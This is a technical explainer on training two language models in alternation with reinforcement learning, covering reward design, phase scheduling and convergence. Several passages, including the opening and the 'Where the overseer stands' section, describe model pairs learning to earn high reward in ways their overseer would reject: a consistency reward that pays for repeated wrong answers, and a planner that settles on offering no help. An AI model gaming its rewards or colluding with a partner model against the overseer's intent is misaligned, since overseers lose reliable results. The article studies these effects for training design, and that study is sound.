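# Training two language models in turn to work with each other: stability, collusion and the multi-agent view

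## How two language models are trained to respond to each other

A large language model is a program that continues text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it and repeats. Developers now often use two or more of these models on one task. One model may draft a plan for another to carry out, or several may answer the same question and then discuss it. The quick way to arrange this is to tell each model its role in a prompt, but the results can be disappointing. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, cite evidence that debates between untrained models do not reliably improve with extra rounds. Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, attribute poor results to planners that have not been trained to plan for the task and executors that follow plans badly.

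The alternative is to train the models on their exchanges with each other, so that each adapts to the other. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. In alternating training, a developer updates one model while keeping its partner fixed, then switches their roles. The developer hopes the pair will do more together than either model could alone, but the models may also learn to earn high scores together in ways that the person relying on them would reject.

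### Learning from scores

A model's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has read into probabilities for its next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response without a reference text to copy, and something outside the model returns a number called the reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Ma, Hu and colleagues point out in *Coevolving with the Other You* (2024) that this is harder with text because the model Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens to choose from at every step and the reward arrives only after the last one.

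A single score also means little without others to compare it with. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. Suppose a model gives four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, which puts the first score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, 0.1875, which is 0.433. Dividing each distance by 0.433 gives the right answer an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The definition in *expo* (2026) also divides the sum of squares by the group size, and it adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Dividing by one less than the group size would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 instead.

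Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage, so a correct first step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake that follows it. With right-or-wrong scores, the advantage of a correct answer is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that is correct. The only correct answer in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would get an advantage of about 7.9, while a correct answer in a group that is half right gets 1. When all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to learning, even if every answer is wrong.

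The update raises or lowers each token's probability according to its advantage, but GRPO limits the change. It takes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the sample. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not increase the objective.

A second restraint, the KL penalty, acts over the whole run. It is named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it grows as the trained policy moves away from a frozen reference version, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference version's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. If both give the token a probability of 0.2, r is 1 and the estimate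 is zero. If training has raised the current policy's probability to 0.4, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19, which is multiplied by the paper's coefficient of 0.04 to give a penalty of about 0.008. Ma and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to stop a model from over-optimising a sparse reward until its output collapses into a narrow, heavily biased range. Some developers do without it. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, removes it from GRPO.

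The frozen reference is easily confused with a frozen partner, but only the partner takes part in the interaction. The reference writes nothing that anyone reads and is used just to measure how far one model has drifted.

### A planner and a solver

The simplest useful pair consists of a planner, which reads a problem x and writes a plan m, and a solver, which reads both the problem and the plan and writes an answer y. Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, built such a pair for mathematics. Write P for the planner's policy and S for the solver's. The probability that the pair produces a particular plan and a particular answer is then

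P(m | x) × S(y | x, m),

where the bar means "given". This product is the joint policy. The planner's factor does not contain y, because the planner commits itself before any answer exists, while the solver's factor contains m. To get the probability of an answer whatever the plan, one adds up the product over all possible plans.

Suppose the planner has only two plans for some problem. It proposes drawing a diagram with probability 0.6 and setting up an equation with probability 0.4. The solver reaches the right answer 50% of the time from the diagram and 80% of the time from the equation. The pair succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, which depends on both policies.

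Over several turns the product simply gets longer, with each model reading what came before:

P(m₁ | x) × S(y₁ | x, m₁) × P(m₂ | x, m₁, y₁) × S(y₂ | x, m₁, y₁, m₂) × …

The planner can now revise its plan after a failed attempt. Other arrangements change what each model's response is conditioned on. In the debates that Park and colleagues train, every model answers in each round and reads all earlier answers from every model. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) considers models that act simultaneously, each on its own history, and the joint policy is again the product of the individual policies. The terms of multi-agent reinforcement learning apply to language models with little adjustment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a formalisation where the prompt is a model's observation,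 its complete response is its action, and the turn limit is the horizon.

GRPO's comparisons make sense only among responses to the same prompt. Four solver answers form a proper group only if all four follow the same plan for the same problem; otherwise a mediocre answer that followed a good plan would look better than it is when compared with answers that followed a bad one. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) forms its groups separately for each agent and each turn. Four plans for one problem also make a group, but a plan can't be scored for correctness directly. One solution, the default in *ReMA*, is to have the solver attempt each plan several times and use the average correctness of the attempts as the planner's reward.

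### A partner that stands still and a partner that learns

When the solver is frozen, the planner's task is an ordinary problem for one learner. The expected reward of a plan m for a problem x is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers y, each weighted by its probability S(y | x, m), and it stays fixed because S does not change. For the planner, the solver is then like a compiler or a game engine. When the planner is frozen instead, its plans become part of the solver's prompts and come from a fixed distribution. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the fixed model as "part of a stationary environment". Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, state the general principle that single-agent algorithms suffice if the other agents are not learning.

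In the example above, training the planner against the frozen solver should push it towards always proposing the equation, which succeeds 80% of the time. This is the planner's best response, the policy that earns it the most reward against that fixed partner. But suppose the solver learns too. It sees more diagrams than equations, since the planner began by favouring diagrams, and its success rate with diagrams rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its success rate with equations stays at 0.8. The planner's best response is now to always propose the diagram, so its earlier training has moved it away from the best policy. Even if the planner had kept its original mixture of 60% diagrams and 40% equations, its expected reward would have risen from 0.62 to 0.86 because the solver changed.

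When two models are trained in turn, each one's learning changes the other's task, a problem called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines it as a change in an agent's expected return when neither its own policy nor the objective environment has changed. Collecting more samples does not average out the change. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that it comes from another agent's structured learning process, not from random noise. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms no longer apply because they assume a stationary environment. The practical effect is less clear. The older overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that learners which ignore the problem may fail to converge in theory but can perform satisfactorily in experiments.

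Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, observed the effect in a pair of language models. One model, the Engineer, writes a harness, a program that runs around the second model, the Solver, and guides it through simulated household tasks. They trained the two models in alternation, saved copies along the way, and later tested one saved harness with an earlier and a later Solver. The same harness lowered the earlier Solver's success rate by 4 points, from 82.5% to 78.5%, and the later Solver's by 17 points, from 48.0% to 31.0%. In one task, the harness failed to register that a sponge was already clean and kept sending the Solver back to wash it. The earlier Solver finished anyway. The later Solver finished in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it.

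However, the later Solver lost 34.5 points even with the harness removed, so mismatch at test time did not cause most of the damage. Wu and colleagues suspect that training under bad guidance taught it worse habits. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

### What each model earns

Whether two models that adapt to each other work toward the same goal depends on their rewards. Under a shared reward, both receive a single score for their joint result. In *JoMoHa*, the Engineer and the Solver are both rewarded based on the outcome of the task. Ma and colleagues have two models answer the same question and give both models the sum of the two answers' scores, so each gains when the other improves. The models' full objectives can still differ, as in *JoMoHa*, where each role also receives a KL penalty for drifting from its own reference version.

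When the two models have different jobs, their rewards often differ in part. In the default setting of *ReMA*, the solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer without it. The planner's reward is the solver's average correctness, with a penalty of 1 if the planner writes out a final answer itself, since otherwise it could solve the problem instead of planning. Park and colleagues describe their rewards as "aligned but not fully identical". Each model gets credit for its own answer and, at a discount, for the later answers of every model in the discussion. The rewards differ more in *SAGE* (2026), where half of the planner's reward comes from a critic's rating of the plan and half from correct formatting, while the solver is rewarded for correct answers. The planner gains nothing directly when the solver succeeds, so the two rewards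 agree only to the extent that the critic can tell which plans are useful.

When two models have opposed rewards, one gains when the other fails. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents *PasoDoble*, in which a Proposer writes mathematics questions and a Solver attempts each one several times. If the Solver succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the Proposer earns 1.1 − p, plus a bonus for variety. Before the bonus, a question the Solver gets right 30% of the time earns the Proposer 0.8, and one it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.2. The opposition is only partial, because a question with a success rate of 20% or less earns the Proposer nothing. Without that threshold, the easiest way for the Proposer to make the Solver fail would be to attach wrong answers to the questions.

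### Which model learns, and when

A developer must also decide which models' weights change at each point in training. In one-sided training, one partner stays frozen throughout. Wu and colleagues used this as a control, training the Solver while a frozen Engineer continued to write harnesses. Lewis and colleagues had already frozen one of two negotiating models in 2017 to keep the other's language from drifting away from English.

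In each phase of alternating training, one model learns while the other stays frozen. A cycle is one phase for each model, and a developer can run many cycles. Qiao and colleagues first train an executor while a frozen planner, running as a server, supplies it with plans. They then freeze the trained executor and train the planner, which completes the cycle. Within a phase the learner's partner is fixed, so the single-agent reasoning above applies. Training is still non-stationary, but the change now comes all at once between phases, when a model resumes learning with a partner that has been trained in the meantime.

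In simultaneous training, both models learn from the same batch of interactions, so each model's partner changes at every update. Zhang and colleagues ran *PasoDoble* under both schedules, calling the simultaneous one "online" and the alternating one "offline". The multi-turn version of *ReMA* is a special case of simultaneous training in which the planner and solver share one set of weights but receive different instructions, and both roles are updated at once. Because they share weights, neither can stay frozen while the other learns.

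"Swap" can refer to changing which model is being updated or to exchanging the models' jobs in the conversation. In alternating training, the models take turns learning but keep their jobs, so the planner remains the planner. In role exchange, the models trade jobs. Ma and colleagues start with two copies of one model, a "pioneer" that answers a question and an "observer" that reads the question and the pioneer's answer before giving its own. The two exchange roles periodically, but both learn throughout. They exchange roles because a model that always sees another model's answer first may become unable to work without one. After practice in both roles, either model can answer alone. A developer could use role exchange and alternating updates together or separately.

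### Where the overseer stands

A third party, the overseer, sets the reward and judges the finished work. The overseer is the person whose interests the two models should serve, or a model acting for that person. Training does not adjust the overseer to earn more reward, and the joint policy has no factor for the overseer. The overseer's wishes affect the two models only through the rewards they receive.

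These rewards nearly always come from a proxy. Ma and colleagues distinguish reward models, which learn from data on human preferences, from fixed rules that experts write. Park and colleagues train a verifier to estimate the probability that an answer will turn out to be correct. A proxy may itself need updating. In one variant of *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model continues to train as the policy improves, so the way answers are scored changes even when only one policy is learning. The reward model is trained to judge answers but earns no reward for its judgments. *PasoDoble* separates judging from earning rewards less clearly, because its Proposer is also being trained and supplies both the questions and the answers used to mark the Solver.

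A stand-in reward can also measure the wrong thing. Besides correctness, Wan and colleagues tried rewarding the planner for consistency, defined as the share of the solver's sampled answers that agree with the most common one. Under that rule, the planner gets 1 when the solver gives the same wrong answer four times, but only 0.75 when three answers are right and one is wrong.

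## How to run alternating training, step by step

A developer who has two models and a reward for each must still decide how to prepare the models, which one to train first, which problems to train on and when to switch to the other model. Two published procedures show how these decisions can be combined. Wan and colleagues used the first to train their planner and solver on 7,500 mathematics problems. The second, from *EviDARL* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2026), is designed for questions that require information from several tables.

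Their pair consists of an extractor and an answerer. The extractor reads the question, each table's column names and one sample row per table, then writes a short Python program. To find the customer who spent the most last year, for example, the program might join a table of customers to a table of orders and add up each customer's spending. The program runs on the complete tables, and the answerer uses its output as evidence to answer the question. If the program crashes or the answerer judges the evidence insufficient, the answerer reads the full tables instead.

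The loop below works for either pair. The upstream model (the planner or the extractor) writes first, and the downstream model (the solver or the answerer) finishes the task. The loop follows the algorithm of Wan and colleagues, but adds a test after each phase and saves a copy of the best pair so far.

```
prepare both models for their roles
store a reference copy of each model
best_pair = copy of both models

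repeat for each cycle:
    for learner in (downstream model, upstream model):
        partner = the other model
        freeze partner
        problems = those the current pair solves 20% to 80% of the time

        repeat until the phase ends:
            draw a batch of problems
            sample several interactions for each problem
            score each interaction with the learner's reward
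            turn the scores into advantages
            mask every token the learner did not write
            update the learner, with a KL penalty towards its reference

        test the pair on validation problems
        if this is the best score so far:
            best_pair = copy of both models

    stop if the best score has not risen for several cycles

return best_pair
```

### Preparing the models

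Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that a model already gives sometimes, so both models need some ability in their roles from the start. Wan and colleagues began with two copies of a model already trained to follow instructions and described each role in a prompt. This was enough for one plan followed by one answer, but for conversations of several turns they first fine-tuned the model on 800 example conversations.

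Li and colleagues first trained both models to imitate examples, a step called a supervised warm-up. They had GPT-5.5 write programs and answers for the 2,123 training questions, kept only the programs that ran, and gave those that led to a wrong answer a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. Before the warm-up, the extractor, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, produced evidence for 78% of the test questions, but a judging model found only 8% of that evidence sufficient. Afterwards, it produced evidence for 83% of the questions, and 63% of that evidence was judged sufficient. Without the warm-up, the extractor would have had few good programs to learn from.

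Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, trained a single model in two alternating roles: solving tasks with tools, and predicting its own next tool call so that the call could start early. When they skipped the warm-up, the reward for predictions lagged and was less stable early in training.

The drawback is that a warm-up usually needs a stronger model to write the examples. The kind of example also matters. In a small experiment, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics model on either GPT-4o's worked solutions or its plans before reinforcement learning. The solutions led to better results on easier problems and the plans on harder ones.

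The end of this preparation is a good time to save the reference copies for the KL penalty. Li and colleagues use each role's warmed-up version as its reference. Keeping the same reference for the whole run limits a model's total drift. If a developer replaced the reference at the start of each phase, the penalty would limit only the drift within that phase, and small drifts could add up to a large one over ten phases. However, a fixed reference also makes useful specialisation harder.

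Wan and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.01, a quarter of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. They dropped the penalty in their multi-turn version to let the models explore more freely. Some runs without it collapsed into endless repetition or empty responses, but the runs they compared differed in their limits on the number and length of turns, so the missing penalty may not be the cause.

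### Separate models, shared weights or adapters

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two copies need about 32 gigabytes before training begins. The learner also needs memory for its gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, and for the optimiser, the routine that applies those changes and keeps running averages of past gradients. A frozen partner needs neither, so alternating training uses less memory than training two full models at once.

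Switching between models also takes time. Ji and colleagues measured this by having either a 4-billion-parameter model or a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model predict the larger model's tool calls. On one set of questions, using the separate model raised the time spent on predictions from 8.3 to 27.4 seconds and peak memory from 8.7 to 10.7 gigabytes. Wan and colleagues avoided such delays in their multi-turn version by using one set of weights for both roles.

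Sharing weights may also help the models learn. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) describes a designer that sets up a team of agents for each task and an executor that acts as each agent in it. With shared weights, the system solved 40.0% of the problems in one mathematics competition and 33.3% in another, compared with 33.3% and 26.7% with separate weights. But each competition has only 30 problems, so each gap is two problems. Sharing also undermines the reason for alternating, because neither role stays frozen while the other trains. The phases determine only which role's responses the model learns from.

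Li and colleagues used adapters as a compromise. These are small sets of extra weights attached to a large model that stays frozen. Their extractor and answerer share one copy of Qwen3-8B, and each has its own adapter of 87.3 million weights, about 1% of the large model's size. Switching roles means swapping adapters while the large model stays in memory, and training one adapter doesn't change the other. This seems the best default for a developer who has limited hardware and wants one partner to stay frozen while the other trains, though an adapter limits how much each role can change.

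### Which model learns first

In both procedures the downstream model learns first. Li and colleagues give a clear reason for this: the answerer's success supplies most of the extractor's reward. The answerer simply gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The extractor's reward is

runs × (0.70 × useful + 0.20 × columns + 0.10 × format − 0.25 × unfiltered − 0.10 × repetitive).

"Runs" is 1 if the program executes and 0 if it fails, so a program that crashes gets no reward. "Useful" is 1 if the frozen answerer reaches the correct answer from the evidence. "Columns" is 1 if the evidence keeps every column that GPT-5.5 listed as necessary for the question, and "format" rewards correct formatting. The penalties discourage the extractor from returning nearly whole tables or writing the same code over and over.

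A perfect program from the extractor earns a reward of 1.00 if the answerer succeeds, but only 0.30 if the answerer makes a mistake. A program that leaves out a necessary column earns 0.80 if the answerer happens to get the right answer anyway. An unreliable answerer can therefore cause a bad program to earn a higher reward than a good one, and training the answerer first reduces such errors. *MetaAgent-X* likewise trains its executor first, because a more reliable executor gives a less noisy measure of each design.

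Wan and colleagues offer another argument for letting the solver lead. If the planner produces only plans that use addition and subtraction, a solver that adapts to it will learn only those operations. The two may then reach a stable state in which both perform poorly. But this argument concerns which model adapts to the other throughout training, and the first phase only partly determines that.

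It is unclear how much the order matters. When Li and colleagues trained only the extractor and paired it with an untrained answerer, accuracy with Qwen3-8B still rose from 20.4% to 50.8%. Even a poor answerer can apparently provide a useful reward, although some of that gain may have come from supervised examples. In one multi-turn variant with separate weights, Wan and colleagues reversed their usual order, starting with the planner and swapping every 10 steps. With phases that short, the first learner has little time to adapt to an untrained partner, so the order probably matters less.

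### Choosing the problems

Wan and colleagues keep only the problems that the current pair solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This avoids many of the groups with identical scores, which give GRPO almost no training signal. If the chance of success is 5%, all eight responses in a group fail 66% of the time. At 20%, this happens 17% of the time, and at 50%, all eight scores are identical less than 1% of the time.

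The test before each phase measures variation in the model about to be trained. Before a solver phase, the planner writes its most likely plan for each problem, and the solver makes ten varied attempts to follow it. Before a planner phase, the planner writes ten varied plans for each problem, and the solver gives its most likely answer to each plan.

The algorithm repeats this selection before every phase because the models have changed, and a problem that was too hard in the first cycle may be suitable in the third. This takes a lot of compute, since ten attempts at each of 7,500 problems come to 75,000 solutions before each phase of training, or 1.5 million over ten cycles. Li and colleagues skip the selection and go through their whole training set in every phase, which leaves them with some uninformative groups.

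Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. A problem with a true success rate of 10% will pass the test about a quarter of the time, because it needs only two successes. This does little harm if the aim is just to remove most of the unhelpful problems.

### Sampling and scoring the interactions

In a solver phase, Wan and colleagues have the frozen planner write four varied plans for each selected problem, so that the solver doesn't learn to follow only the most likely plan.

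When the upstream model is learning, its scores are more reliable if its partner attempts each of its outputs several times. *MetaAgent-X* compares four designs per problem, each executed four times, with eight designs executed once each. Repeated execution gave better results, 40.0% against 33.3% on one competition and 33.3% against 30.0% on another. But it also used 16 executions per problem instead of eight, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

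The developer must then decide which responses to compare with each other. Li and colleagues grouped the answerer's responses to extracted evidence separately from its responses to full tables, because the two kinds of input are so different.

A shared reward is simple, and it gives neither model a way to gain at the expense of the joint result. On hard tasks, though, the extractor may learn nothing from it, because all eight of its programs get 0 if the answerer fails on every one. With a separate extractor reward, calculated by the formula above, programs with all the necessary columns would still earn 0.30, and programs without them 0.10.

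GRPO amplifies these small differences. Suppose half of the eight programs earn 0.30 and the other half 0.10. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the programs had earned 1 and the other half 0. In the first case, the extractor learns entirely from GPT-5.5's list of columns, although the formula gives that list a weight of only 0.20. A developer who adds partial rewards should therefore check that each is worth pursuing on its own.

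### Updating only the learner's tokens

A finished interaction contains text from both models, but the update should change the probabilities of only the tokens the learner wrote, since only those are its actions. Developers do this with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that removes all other tokens from the update calculation. The partner's tokens stay in the text because the learner needs them as context.

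The mask is simple when there is one plan and one answer, because the plan is part of the solver's prompt, but it takes more care when the models take turns. In *Allspark* (2026), a weak model and a frozen student alternate in extending a single line of reasoning, and the student gives the final answer. The training calculation includes only the weak model's reasoning tokens, excluding the student's tokens and the markers that separate the turns. Without the mask, a correct final answer would also train the weak model to imitate whatever the student wrote.

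### When to end a phase and swap

A phase that is too short gives the learner little time to adapt before its partner changes, while one that is too long may fit the learner closely to a version of its partner that is about to change. Li and colleagues compared several phase lengths using Qwen3-8B and MMQA, a set of questions that each require two or three tables. An epoch is one pass through the training questions, or 66 updates in their setup. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

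| When the learner changes | Two-table questions | Three-table questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Once, after training the extractor | 44.80 | 31.68 |
| Every epoch | 70.59 | 61.76 |
| Every half-epoch | 69.23 | 61.76 |
| Every update, after one full cycle of epochs | 65.16 | 59.80 |

The results for an epoch and a half-epoch differ by about three of the 323 test questions, too few to favour either. Swapping after every update led to about 14 fewer correct answers. The run with only one phase per model did much worse, falling below the 58.82% and 53.92% that the pair had scored after its warm-up. Li and colleagues explain that the extractor could not respond once the answerer had changed. However, this run also trained the extractor first, so the result can't separate the effect of the missing cycles from that of the order.

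Ji and colleagues also found that very short phases did badly. With the same total number of updates, average task success was 10.3% when the roles swapped after every update, 22.9% after every two and 24.4% after every four. It reached 26.1% when four updates for solving tasks were followed by eight for predicting tool calls. However, swapping after every two updates gave the highest task success on one of the three test sets. The two roles share all their weights, which probably makes rapid swapping more disruptive than it would be for separate models.

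An experiment in *EpiAgent* (2026) suggests that phases can be too long as well as too short. The experiment alternates between two stages of training for models that play Kuhn poker, a simple three-card betting game. Switching at intervals of 10 gave an average reward of 0.181, compared with 0.041 at intervals of 5 and 0.039 at intervals of 15.

These intervals do not transfer directly between setups, because the amount of data per update varies widely. An epoch in the procedure of Li and colleagues has 66 updates, each with 32 questions and eight responses per question, or about 17,000 responses. The multi-turn variant of Wan and colleagues swaps after only 10 steps, but each step has 128 problems and 16 interactions per problem, so the phase contains more data, about 20,000 interactions. A better guide to when to swap is how much the learner's performance has changed since the last swap.

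The number of cycles varies too. For mathematics, Wan and colleagues ran three cycles with their two Llama models and ten with Qwen2.5-7B, and set the number of passes through the data to four in each case. They used one cycle to train models to judge which of two responses was better. Li and colleagues used three cycles of two epochs, one for each model, for a total of 396 updates.

More cycles can make the pair worse. In Wu and colleagues' alternating run, which used long phases, success on household tasks rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. A developer who looked only at the last pair would have concluded that the method had failed, although the pair from the first stage was better than the starting one.

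The loop therefore tests the pair after every phase and saves the best version. In *Reciprocal Co-Training*, Tian, Kitessa and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a language model and a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They stopped after five iterations without improvement on validation data. That rule would not have ended Wu and colleagues' run in time, because its decline lasted only three stages, but a saved copy would have preserved the pair that scored 90.5%.

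*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. It alternates between training a model and revising the software that guides it, and accepts a revision only if it improves validation performance with the updated model held fixed. A developer could accept or reject each phase of training in the same way, but this might reject phases that help only after the partner has adapted. In *MetaAgent-X*, the reward stayed roughly level while the designer was trained and rose sharply when the executor was trained. A sensible compromise is to undo a phase if performance clearly falls, but keep it if there is merely no immediate gain.

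If the roles share weights, the developer should clear the optimiser's running averages at each swap. Otherwise, they push the new role's updates in directions that suited the old one. When Ji and colleagues left this step out, rewards were lower and less stable. Separate models or adapters can each keep their own averages, though these may be out of date if the partner has trained for a long time in between.

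### How much the training added

On MMQA, three cycles of alternating training raised the exact-match score of the Qwen3-8B pair from 57.28% after the supervised warm-up to 67.80%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 323. Li and colleagues found a similar gain with Llama-3.1-8B, from 52.63% to 63.16%. Both models seem to have contributed. With Qwen3-8B, the share of questions for which the extractor produced evidence rose from 83% to 93%, and the share of that evidence judged sufficient rose from 63% to 71%.

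Most of the improvement came from the warm-up, since the same pair scored only 20.43% when prompted without any training. The further gain is still too large to attribute to the choice of test questions alone. But it is measured against the pair's own score after the warm-up, so it shows that the additional training helped without showing that the training had to alternate. Li and colleagues also cite these same test scores as their reason for swapping every epoch, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

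They acknowledge that freezing the partner within each phase does not guarantee convergence, and that they did not measure how much results vary between training runs. Another run with the same settings but different random samples might therefore gain noticeably more or less than 10 points. Developers comparing phase lengths or update orders should repeat each option several times before trusting a difference of a few points.

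## Whether alternating training converges, and to what

Alternating training raised the score of Li and colleagues' pair of models by about 10 points, but Wu and colleagues' pair ended more than 50 points below its starting score. Whether a run converges, and to what, depends first on how the two models' rewards are related. When the models share one reward, the answer looks simple in theory.

### Why a shared score should settle

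Write J(P, S) for the pair's expected score when the planner follows policy P and the solver follows policy S. If answers are simply right or wrong, J is the share of problems the pair solves, so it lies between 0 and 1. Now assume that no phase lowers J. A solver phase replaces S₀ with S₁, a planner phase then replaces P₀ with P₁, and so on, which gives

J(P₀, S₀) ≤ J(P₀, S₁) ≤ J(P₁, S₁) ≤ J(P₁, S₂) ≤ …

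The score never falls and never exceeds 1, so it must converge to a limit. Each step of the argument works because the partner is frozen. Only the learner's policy differs between the two sides of each inequality, so the pair's score rises by whatever the learner gains.

This does not prove that the score reaches its maximum or that the policies stop changing. The score could rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675, with each gain half the last, and approach 0.7 although another pair of policies would score 1. The policies could also keep changing while the score stays level, for instance if the planner drifts between two equally good ways of wording its plans. A run in which neither model learns anything also meets the condition.

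A stronger conclusion requires the further assumption that each phase ends with a best response to the frozen partner and changes the learner's policy only if the score rises. If each model has a finite number of policies, the pair can never return to an earlier combination, because that combination had a lower score. Training must therefore stop at an equilibrium, where neither model can raise the score by changing alone. Language models have a continuous range of policies, so a full proof takes more work, but an equilibrium is still the most that can be proved this way.

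### How far real training meets the conditions

Wan and colleagues use this argument to explain why *ReMA* should converge. They treat the planner and the solver as two blocks of one large model and describe the training as block coordinate ascent, which improves one block while holding the other fixed, then switches. For each block they rely on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy. TRPO estimates the new policy's score from data collected under the old policy, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. This gives a lower bound on the true score, and an update that raises the bound cannot reduce the true score. Wan and colleagues conclude that the pair reaches a point where no update to either model alone can improve J.

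However, the two models in *ReMA* don't maximise the same J, because the solver is penalised 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a badly formatted one. For example, a solver that answers correctly 50% of the time, gives a well-formatted wrong answer 20% of the time and a badly formatted one 30% of the time would have an average reward of 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1. If training removed all the formatting mistakes but correct answers fell to 45%, the average would rise to 0.45 − 0.275 = 0.175, even though the pair would succeed less often. The convergence analysis avoids this problem by treating formatting as a constraint on the update, but the default rewards add it to the score.

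The argument can hold even when the two rewards differ. Monderer and Shapley's *Potential Games* (1996) studies games that have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone changes policy. Players who take turns improving their own rewards therefore keep raising the potential, just as they would raise a shared score. The planner's penalty for writing out a final answer doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the planner. The solver's formatting penalty can prevent it if some plans lead to more formatting mistakes than others. The planner could then choose plans that raise correctness slightly but greatly increase the solver's penalty, and no single quantity would have to rise from phase to phase. This probably matters little once the solver has learned the format.

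In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the planner had to choose between breaking a problem into parts, rewriting it more simply, and leaving the solver to answer unaided, and it had to state its choice in a strict format. With two 1-billion-parameter models, the planner soon settled on offering no help, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the penalties for formatting errors. With two 8-billion-parameter models, it learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Offering no help may have been the small planner's best response, given how bad it was at following the format, but it meant that the solver worked alone.

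J must also measure the same thing in every phase, but *ReMA* selects new problems of medium difficulty before each phase. A phase can therefore raise success on the selected problems while lowering it on the easier ones left out.

The argument also assumes that one can evaluate J exactly, but developers estimate it from samples. If a pair's true success rate is 70%, a test on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so it can't show whether a phase raised or lowered the rate by one point.

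Finally, TRPO's guarantee requires a small change in the learner's behaviour on every possible input. Wan and colleagues' main experiments use REINFORCE++, an algorithm that needs less compute, and its clipping discourages large changes but doesn't prevent them. The assumption that no phase makes the pair worse failed at least three times for Wu and colleagues' pair, because its performance on the tested tasks declined in three stages and at least one phase in each must have lowered it.

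### Settling on the worse of two solutions

Even if every phase meets the conditions, the pair can end up with a poor solution. Suppose a planner can write its plans in notation A or B, and the solver must choose which to expect. The pair scores 0.7 if both use A, 1.0 if both use B, and 0 if they differ.

Suppose the frozen partner uses B with probability q. The learner then earns 0.7 × (1 − q) by using A and q by using B, so B is better only when q is greater than 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. If q starts at 0.3, A earns 0.49 and B earns 0.30, so the learner moves to A. In the next phase, the other model faces a partner that always uses A, so it moves to A as well. The score then stays at 0.7, because a model that switched to B alone would earn nothing. More samples would not help, because A is already each model's best response to its partner.

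Which model learns first can determine the outcome. For example, the planner might start out using B 60% of the time while the solver expects B 30% of the time. If the planner learns first, it responds to the solver's 30% and chooses A, and the solver follows. If the solver learns first, it responds to the planner's 60% and chooses B, and the pair scores 1.0.

The economist Roy Radner studied this problem in *Team Decision Problems* (1962) for teams whose members share a goal but have different information. He asked when a result that no member can improve alone is the best the team can achieve. This holds if the team's payoff is smooth and concave in all the members' decisions together, like a single rounded hill. The score in the notation example has two peaks, at 0.7 and 1.0. If both models use each notation half the time, they score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.425, which is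 lower than either peak. To get from one peak to the other, the models would have to change together and pass through these lower scores.

Alternation does prevent the endless cycling that can occur when both models update at once. Suppose the planner starts with A and the solver with B. If each simultaneously switches to the best response to the other's last policy, the planner moves to B and the solver to A. They still disagree, so they keep swapping and the score stays at 0. If only one model learns at a time, they agree after a single phase, on B if the planner learns first and on A if the solver does.

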